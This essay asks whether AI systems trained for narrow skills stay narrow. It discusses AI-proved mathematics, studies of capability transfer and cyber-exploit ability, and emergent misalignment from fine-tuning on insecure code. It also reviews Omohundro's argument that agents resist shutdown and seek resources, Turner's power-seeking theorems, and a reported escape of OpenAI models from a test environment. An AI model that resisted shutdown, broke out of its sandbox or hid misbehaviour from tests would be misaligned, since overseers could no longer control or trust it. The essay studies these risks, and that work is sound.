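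It is still unclear how much of the release is correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the rest to be right or fixable but thought some contained errors, possibly serious ones. Checking the manuscripts is slow because many are badly written. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a colleague of one mathematician says he tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

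The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that the real part is always 1/2. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin margin where the real part is close to 1, and this margin narrowed as the imaginary part grew. One OpenAI manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whatever its imaginary part, and a second claims a weaker bound of 11/12 by another method.

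To see what this is worth, let $\theta$ be the upper limit of the zeros' real parts, $N(x)$ the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ the standard estimate of that number. Then for some constant $C$,

$$|N(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\,x^{\theta}\log x .$$

If we make $x$ a hundred million times larger and ignore the slowly growing logarithm, the largest possible error grows by a factor of ten million when $\theta = 7/8$, but only ten thousand when $\theta = 1/2$.

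Specialists analysed this result much faster than most of the others. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had developed. By late October Dunn believed that the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. The AI also had some help. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026), kwnorton notes that OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for the zeta work and that people edited the 11/12 paper to make it readable.

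### The hypothesis itself

A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had been working with an unreleased version of Claude, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. This made it much easier to judge whether the 7/8 claim is true. If every zero has real part 1/2, none lies beyond 7/8, even if OpenAI's own argument contains a mistake.

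Mathematicians had good reason to be wary of a 17-million-line proof that nobody had read. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. The volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, which ruled out the kind of mistake that spoiled Aristotle's result. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written by different groups in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

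Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize, and its rules require a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even so, there is little doubt that the theorem is true.

The proposal for a machine that only writes proofs has two parts. The proofs are checked mechanically, and people see only the verdict. The checking worked here, on the hardest test anyone had proposed. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's explanation in English read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. Nobody restricted what people could see, and Alpöge talked to Claude for about six weeks while they worked on the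 proof.

By his account, the proof was a joint effort. He saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem, where Claude then made advances that left him "in awe". Quanta Magazine adds that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the human guide's expertise. Claude had already attempted a proof that summer, after an Anthropic employee told it to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. That attempt failed, but it raised the proven lower bound on the proportion of zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said that the company didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof.

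The first machine to take a leading part in proving the Riemann hypothesis was a general language model. This supports the pessimists' view that such a machine would be broad, more like an open-ended planner than a wing optimiser, but it gives less support to their view of the danger. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing equipment. The real search took about six weeks and caused no such catastrophe. But a single project guided by an expert is much too little evidence to establish that such projects are reliably safe.

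This also doesn't show that the job needed a general model, because the leading companies put enormous resources into their general models and some of the gap may reflect spending. When OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had used their ideas and about $15 million of computing power. OpenAI denied the allegations. If that figure is roughly right, a specialised prover with the same budget might also do far better than silver. General models succeeded first, however, and anyone who wants to keep mathematical AI narrow now has to accept either a delay or a large expense.

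People also disagree about how far the ability extends, and the proof does not settle the question. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Understanding AI considers the possibility that the ability hardly extends beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

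### Proteins, weather and chess

According to one popular explanation, specialised systems keep their lead only where inputs and outputs have a fixed form and there is plenty of data, or a simulation that can produce it. General models should lead where the system has to understand the task from language and carry out many kinds of step.

Chess meets both conditions fully. A program takes a position and returns a legal move, and it can generate as many practice games as it needs by playing itself. AlphaFold takes a sequence built from twenty amino acids and returns the position of each atom, and its designers could train it on the many protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Weather forecasting is similar. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program from 2023, takes the recent state of the atmosphere at about a million points on a grid and predicts the state six hours later.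 Its successor, GenCast, produces many possible forecasts so that meteorologists can judge how likely different outcomes are. The European weather centre, ECMWF, now runs its own AI forecasting model every day. All three models learned from several decades of reconstructed global weather.

A language model would struggle to compete directly with specialised programs at weather forecasting or chess. GraphCast predicts more than 200 million numbers for each six-hour step, and a chatbot would have to write them out one after another as text. A chess engine examines millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write about one. Specialised programs will therefore probably stay cheaper to run for these jobs, even if they are not always more accurate.

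Genomics is harder to classify. A program that predicts how a change in DNA affects a gene's activity has a fixed input and output. But laboratories have measured those effects in only some kinds of cell, and nobody can simulate the rest reliably. Deciding what a rare variant means for a particular patient also requires reading case reports and weighing a family history, which favours a general model. It may well be best to have a specialised program predict the variant's effect and a general model assess what it means for the patient.

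Mathematics shows that the two conditions are not enough. AlphaProof had a fixed output, a Lean proof, and 80 million statements to practise on, but general models overtook it. The geometry programs met the same conditions and still do extremely well. The difference seems to be how much mathematics a system needs to get from the question to the answer. A geometry proof uses a short list of constructions and rules, so a program can try them more or less exhaustively. Alpöge writes that his proof contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need, and OpenAI's zeta result came from connecting existing ideas from different places. A system has to know a lot of mathematics to find such connections, even though the final check is mechanical.

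The explanation is better with a third condition, that the work in between must involve only a few kinds of step. Chess, weather and protein structure all meet this condition. Drug discovery as a whole doesn't, but many of its parts do, which fits Aguirre's picture of experts using strong tools for separate parts of a project. But forecasts of this kind can become outdated. About five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao suggested that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

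A fair test would also have to be stricter than the usual ones. To compare a general model with AlphaFold, researchers would need newly discovered proteins whose structures nobody had published. They would have to stop the model from running AlphaFold, because a capable model would otherwise do so and get the same results.

### A general model that calls a specialised program

Outside such tests there is no reason to forbid this, and the combination can be excellent. Let $g_i$ be a general model's competence at task $i$, and $s_i$ the competence of a specialised program. If the model knows when to call the program and passes on the question correctly, the pair's competence is

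$$c_i \ge \max(g_i, s_i).$$

A chatbot that can call a chess engine plays chess as well as the engine does and can still do everything else it could do before. The combined system is as broad as the chatbot alone and more competent, so it doesn't count as limited AI, however narrow the program it calls.

Engineers can instead use the general model only while they build the specialised one. AlphaProof's developers did something close to this: they used Gemini to supply training problems and had people translate the contest problems. A company could use a general model under close supervision and release only a narrow prover. Users would get a limited system, provided that training had left the prover with little ability outside mathematics. But the company would still have the general model, so this arrangement would make the product safer without reducing the risks inside the laboratory.

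Another option is to keep the general model in use but let people see only a checker's verdict. The Riemann proof gives an idea of what that would cost. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. To somebody who was 99% sure of it, the verdict "true" conveyed

$$-\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.0145 \text{ bits},$$

or about a seventieth of the information in a coin toss. It was still worth having, because mathematicians had proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the hypothesis holds, and those results no longer depend on an assumption. But mathematicians mainly want the new ideas. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, was "super excited" but pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The quickest way to get an explanation is probably to ask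 the model that wrote the proof, and anyone who does that has given up the restriction that made the arrangement safe.

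## How training for one skill produces others

A company that tries to train an AI to be good only at mathematics may end up with one that has other skills too. Some skills depend on so many simpler ones that the practical way to teach them is to train on a wide range of material, which produces a broader system than the company wanted. In other cases, engineers train a system on a single subject and it also improves at others, which researchers call transfer. Either way, the system gains the extra skills during training, so rules about how customers may use the product come too late to prevent it.

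### A puzzle that needs its parts

To study the need for wide training, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used an artificial puzzle about parity. The parity of a set of binary digits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In a small version of the puzzle, each example has six digits and two switches, A and B. If only A is on, the answer is the parity of the first and fourth digits. If only B is on, it is the parity of the second and sixth. If both are on, it is the parity of all four. For the string 101101, A gives 0 (two ones), B gives 1 (a single one), and both together give 1 (three ones). The training data contains many examples with their correct answers, but doesn't specify which digits belong to which switch.

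The real puzzle had 64 digits and four switches, each with its own four digits, so when all the switches were on, the answer was the parity of 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on this composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were composite and the rest used one switch at a time. In this group, 27 networks learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples.

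Parity is hard to learn because partial knowledge of it is worthless. A network that uses 15 of the 16 relevant digits does no better than guessing, since the last digit is as likely to be 1 as 0 and reverses the answer. Training makes small changes that reduce the loss, and here hardly any small change does. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four, which gives a rough idea of how much easier the single-switch tasks are. Once a network has learned those, it can build the composite answer from them:

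$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_{16} = p_A \oplus p_B \oplus p_C \oplus p_D$$

Here each $x$ is one of the relevant digits, each $p$ is the parity of one switch's four digits, and $\oplus$ takes the parity of the values it joins. This reduces a problem about 16 digits to one about four values that the network can already compute.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer computes the four values and its second layer combines them. Networks with two such layers learned much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably. But 19 of the 40 single-layer networks also learned the composite task from the mixture, so the mixture must also help in some other way.

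Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. Developers can train many specialised systems on data from a single domain. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a broad body of text as a language model does. The networks in the puzzle also needed only modest breadth, which was practice at the four components of their task. A developer who knew those components could train a network on them alone and still get a narrow system.

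For most valuable work, nobody has a list of what a model needs to learn. Michaud and colleagues point out that the best coding models also know about Roman history and home cooking. Programming seems unlikely to require either, but a company that can't tell which parts of human writing a programming model needs will find it easier to train on nearly all of it than to find out. The company could try to remove the unneeded skills afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tried this, with mixed results.

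### Scores that rise together

Models that are good at one subject tend to be good at others, as we would expect if training in one subject improves performance in others. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares how different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, rank the same models. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

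Statisticians can summarise this pattern by supposing that each model $m$ has a single level of general ability, $g_m$, and that its score on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \lambda_b\, g_m + e_{mb},$$

where $\lambda_b$ is how strongly that benchmark depends on general ability and $e_{mb}$ is whatever is left over. They then ask how much of the variation in scores the first term can account for. The answer was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Newer studies put it higher: almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks.

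The exact share doesn't mean much, because it depends on which tests and models are included. The study with the 75% figure acknowledges that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, which would inflate it. Researchers also disagree about whether one factor is enough. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found a single general factor with another from that year that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Still, every analysis finds that a model's score in one field is a good predictor of its scores in others.

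It is tempting to conclude that teaching a model mathematics also teaches it other things, but the correlations can't establish this. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have also had more lessons. AI models have an equivalent of age. Later models have usually had more computing power and more data of every kind. Suppose that scores in mathematics and coding each had a correlation of 0.85 with the amount of computing, and that nothing else connected them. Their correlation with each other would then be

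$$0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72,$$

almost exactly the median that Epoch AI found, without any transfer at all. The 0.85 is only an assumption, but Epoch AI itself warns that computing power and release dates have a large influence on its figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so training a model for one skill would strongly improve its others. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and companies pay to train each one. Training for one skill would then hardly improve the others, and a company could keep a system narrow by not paying to train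 them.

After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern that gives a little evidence for the contingent world. It separated models that were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The first group were Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic was known for concentrating on coding agents. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Claude's mathematical reasoning has since improved, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5. Ability may have spread from coding to mathematics, or Anthropic may have started to invest in mathematics. Researchers can't tell which from the scores, so they have to train a model on one subject and test it on others.

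### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model with about 14 billion weights. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. For one copy they used imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions from a stronger model. For another they used reinforcement, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes those that reach the correct answer more likely. They then tested the copies on mathematics and on subjects that the training had not covered. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

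| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation made it worse at coding and much worse at following instructions, whereas reinforcement improved it at every subject in the table. This fits what Huan and colleagues found when they tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models from other developers. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains, though they carried over better in models trained with reinforcement.

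Gains from reinforcement seem to carry over to other subjects better than gains from imitation because reinforcement changes the model less. The model learns from text it wrote itself, so its habits in other subjects stay largely intact. When Huan and colleagues compared the models' word choices before and after training, reinforcement had mainly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation had changed many words unrelated to the problems. A model more inclined to write "but" and reconsider a step could plausibly do better in physics or programming too.

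The size of the transfer is easy to exaggerate. The largest gain outside mathematics was in planning, where imitation did slightly better than reinforcement, but the mathematics problems probably did not teach the model to plan. It had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and more likely it learned to work through a question before answering, or to answer in a form that the test accepts. After reinforcement, scores in science, coding and medicine rose by an average of about 26% of their starting values, compared with about 176% on the four mathematics tests that Huan and colleagues used.

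Later experiments support the idea that training often brings out abilities that a model already has. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a smaller Qwen model with reinforcement learning on one of four domains. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whichever domain they chose. Because training in other subjects helped about as much as training in mathematics, the model probably already knew a good deal of mathematics, and the training only made it more likely to use that knowledge. Its performance in science improved less readily, and its skill at logic problems and puzzles hardly improved unless the researchers trained it on those problems directly.

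*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics itself did. But performance on open-ended requests improved only when a model scored the replies, and it improved more when the training requests were more open-ended. Training only on mathematics with checkable answers would therefore produce a much weaker assistant, whereas a company that only wanted a pleasant chat assistant could make it better at mathematics by accident.

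Even between two technical subjects, transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), researchers trained small models to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Training on mathematics made the models better at picking computer programs, but training on programs did little to improve their choices in mathematics. The researchers think coding produced smaller gains partly because its training signal is less reliable, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests.

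An experiment in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) makes it less likely that models merely learn the format of test answers. Researchers trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, and the models' scores rose on four standard tests of mathematical reasoning, even though the training included no examples or answer formats from those tests. The researchers attribute the transfer to reinforcement and not to the imitation stage before it, in line with Huan and colleagues. But all four tests are close to the subject of the training, and the models had presumably read a lot of mathematics beforehand.

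Training for one skill does improve others, but unevenly. Gains spread further with reinforcement than with imitation. Training in almost any other subject improves mathematics, but it helps very little with puzzles. Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models might transfer more, because they have more existing knowledge for training to bring out.

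### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The best-known claim of drift in a leading model concerns computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more cases.

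Anthropic's researchers wrote that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They said the abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also make the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a company that trains a model to program better will also make it better at breaking into computer systems, even if it doesn't intend to.

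There is little doubt that the model has this ability. The UK government's AISI tested it independently and found it an improvement on earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* warns that reports from companies that used the model don't show how much better it is at finding flaws, because earlier models might have found the same flaws. This is less of a problem for the Firefox comparison, which gave both models the same test.

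People disagree more about where the ability came from. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks using reinforcement learning. Attacks suit this kind of training because checking whether one has worked is much easier than inventing it, and there is plenty of software to practise on. He also points out that the model improved enormously in security, substantially in software engineering and much less in most other areas. A general gain would not obviously produce this pattern. He has no inside information, however, and calls his view highly speculative. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?*, suggests instead that unintended practice during training contributed, though some readers replied that general programming skill would be enough to explain the result.

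A later Anthropic model provides a somewhat better test. When the company released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it said it had intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks (quoted in Willison). Opus 5 was still better at them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had also kept away from such training. Quartz (2026) compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for security at the time. Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. These figures come from Anthropic's own test (SecurityWeek).

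Finding a flaw is close to what any careful programmer does when reviewing code, so it makes sense that this skill would come with general coding ability. Writing an exploit requires techniques that programmers rarely need. But the result is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations. If skill at exploits followed from general ability alone, Opus 5 should have had more of it. Perhaps Mythos 5 had relevant practice that Opus 5 did not. The two models may also differ in other relevant ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment like the one with Qwen3-14B.

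A model can learn about computer security without being trained specifically for it. Opus 5 learned from a large collection of public web pages, which presumably include a great deal of writing on the subject. Some companies also train for the skill directly. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software flaws, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The rapid improvement of AI at computer security is therefore partly deliberate.

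The pessimists' case depends on only part of Anthropic's claim. If a model becomes nearly as good as the best at finding security flaws even though its developer tries not to teach it security, then training it only to write software does not reliably limit what it can do to other people's computers.

### When bad behaviour spreads

Training can also spread a model's behaviour from one subject to another, even if its abilities stay the same. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

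In the standard example, researchers fine-tune a general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, on programs that contain security flaws. They then ask it questions unrelated to programming, for instance what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, or what to suggest to someone who is bored. Some of its answers are now harmful or hostile, although the fine-tuning examples contained only code.

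*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, and found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. It also found that fine-tuning changed this activity in moderately to highly similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated questions. Fine-tuning seems to have pushed the model in much the same direction whatever the subject, which would explain why training on code affects advice to a bored person. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less misbehaviour elsewhere, but had no clear success.

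*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a developer could easily miss the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with varying shares of insecure code, then asked it questions in different contexts. The model misbehaved most when the prompt included a template that looked like code, and moderately more often than usual when the prompt only mentioned a Python programmer. Common remedies can hide the misbehaviour without removing it, so a model may pass a test of ordinary questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

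This doesn't make the model more capable, so it isn't drift in the strict sense. But it matters because the safety of a general model depends on its good behaviour. A hospital that fine-tunes such a model on a narrow task might make it behave worse outside that task. A passively safe system such as the wing optimiser doesn't have this problem.

### Why AlphaZero only plays games

AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, is the clearest case of training in one skill that doesn't produce others. Google DeepMind used the same general training procedure for all three games but ran it separately for each, which produced a different network each time. The network that plays chess can't play Go or answer a question about history. Epoch AI says that AlphaGo, an earlier program, was superhuman at Go but that it made no sense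 to ask it to do anything else.

This is partly because the network has no way to express another skill. A Go network takes in a board position and chooses among 362 moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing. With a thousand times more computing power it would choose better moves, but it still could not write a sentence or run a program. Text is much less restrictive, since a person can put almost any task into words or computer code, and a language model can reply in the same form.

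AlphaZero's data were just as restricted, because it learned only from games against itself. A language model's training text describes law, cooking, chemistry and people's motives, and predicting the next word well requires some grasp of all of them. This difference in data is probably the most important one for the transfer experiments. Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, but they started with a model already trained on text about nearly everything, whereas AlphaZero started with random weights and had no other abilities to bring out.

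These features let us judge in advance which limited systems are likely to pick up other skills during training. Weather models and AlphaFold resemble AlphaZero in both respects, so making them larger should make them better at forecasting weather and predicting protein shapes. A medical or legal assistant made by fine-tuning a language model is much more likely to have other skills emerge, even if every fine-tuning example is about medicine or law. The parity networks fall in between. They started with random weights and could only answer 0 or 1, but skills still spread among the tasks they could express, because some of those tasks were parts of others.

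How far this spreading goes in language models is unclear. Michaud and colleagues ask whether the models' apparent generality comes from many separate skills or from a single algorithm. If the skills are separate, engineers could in principle build a strong specialist by keeping only the skills it needs, but if there is a single algorithm, a specialist as strong as a general model might be very hard to make. The experiments so far don't fully match either possibility, since reinforcement on mathematics helps with coding but reinforcement on other subjects barely helps with puzzles. For now, a developer who trains a language model to write software should expect it to get better at finding security flaws too, but has much less reason to expect improvement on logic puzzles.

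## Whether a limited system would try to improve itself

Developers decide when to train a system, even if they can't predict everything it will learn. A finished system that made itself more capable would be harder to guard against, because nobody would have decided to make it stronger. In the classic argument that this would happen, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claims that nearly any goal gives a sufficiently powerful system a reason to improve itself. If he is right, giving a system a modest goal doesn't help much. But chess engines and route planners don't meet the conditions his argument depends on, although some language-model agents partly do.

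### A chess robot that resists the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers took special precautions. It would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without caring who got hurt, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

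1. An intelligent system takes the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve its goal. It doesn't matter whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.
2. Once the system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware. A better algorithm would help in every later game, so such changes are especially valuable.
3. A change that accidentally altered the goal would do lasting damage, judged by the present goal. The system therefore has reason to study itself, make its goal explicit and protect it.
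4. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever. A system that removes such flaws ends up with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.
5. A robot wins no games after somebody switches it off, so it has reason to prevent that.
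6. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it has reason to acquire more of them.

Omohundro doubts that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. If they put a barrier around the system's code, the system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to editing itself, it might build a separate program to do the forbidden work. But he doesn't think the bad behaviour is inevitable. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes the drives as tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

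The argument requires a system with a goal about the world. Omohundro gives the contrasting example of a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in the internal register where it counts its wins. It could increase the number directly and never play chess again. The system must also model itself as something it can change, or it will never consider an action like "edit my search code". It must be able to make the change, which takes programming skill and access to the code. And it must foresee that the change would help. Omohundro mentions this last condition himself when he says the system must have some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

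| Condition | Chess engine | Route planner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal about the world | No, only about positions on a board | Barely: it minimises travel time on a map | Often, because users set it tasks in the world |
| Model of itself as changeable | No | No | Yes, from text about AI and software |
| Ability to make the change | No | No | Partly: it may edit its notes and tools, but usually not its weights |
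| Foresight that the change helps | No | No | To some extent |

A chess engine searches only sequences of legal moves. Resisting the off switch isn't a legal move, so the search would never include it, however much computing power the engine had. Omohundro's chess-playing robot is a different kind of machine, because its model of the world includes plugs and other computers. Chess programs get stronger because people improve them. Even AlphaZero practised against itself only because engineers ran its training that way.

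A route planner could come a little closer to trying to improve itself if engineers let it send a few cars down unfamiliar roads to find out how long those roads take to drive. It would then be choosing actions that improve its own later performance. But it would learn only about roads, so it would get better at planning routes without becoming able to do anything else.

Language-model agents are the worrying case, because they can represent their own situation and many ways of changing it. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into another company's computers, treating barriers as problems to solve. That supports one part of Omohundro's argument, though the break-in wasn't self-improvement.

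Even a system that meets all four conditions may have no reason to improve itself if the change costs too much. Suppose that a change would make each later task go better by an amount $\Delta$, that $n$ tasks remain, and that making the change costs $k$ in the same units. It is worth making only if

$$n\Delta > k.$$

Omohundro's robot expects to play chess indefinitely, so $n$ has no limit and the benefit of any lasting improvement eventually outweighs the effort of making it. An agent that has to book one train ticket has $n = 1$. It could still gain from a quick improvement, such as writing a short program to compare fares, but not from a month of redesigning itself. Developers can therefore weaken the incentive to self-improve by giving a system short, separate tasks.

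### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Instrumental convergence is the broader idea that different goals give agents similar reasons for action. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into a mathematical theorem, though the theorem concerns power in general, not self-improvement in particular.

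Turner and colleagues describe an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible. They ask what is optimal for most reward functions, rather than for one in particular.

A small example shows how the counting works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it can choose between two places, A and B, and stay there for good. Only the average reward over the long run matters. Take the rewards 1, 2 and 3 and assign them to shutdown, A and B in every possible order. There are six orders, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. With $m$ places on the right, shutdown is best in only

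$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. Where one action leads to a set of long-run options that contains a relabelled copy of another action's options, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting outcomes that immediate death would rule out. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's real score.

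Their measure of power is the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for $s$ itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values a reward at the next step compared with the same reward now, and the fraction in front keeps the total on the scale of a single reward. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state that offers a free choice between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

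Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and that the policies real systems learn are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that agents following optimal policies would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense takes power from others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement of optimality and extends the result to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes.

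Power in these theorems means power within the environment that the model describes. If the states are positions on a chessboard, an agent that keeps its options open is only keeping more chess positions within reach. It could seek computers or a better version of itself only if the states included them. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a narrow system to act outside its domain. They may apply to a language-model agent, whose possible actions include much of what people can do with a computer.

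### Valuable to have and worth pursuing

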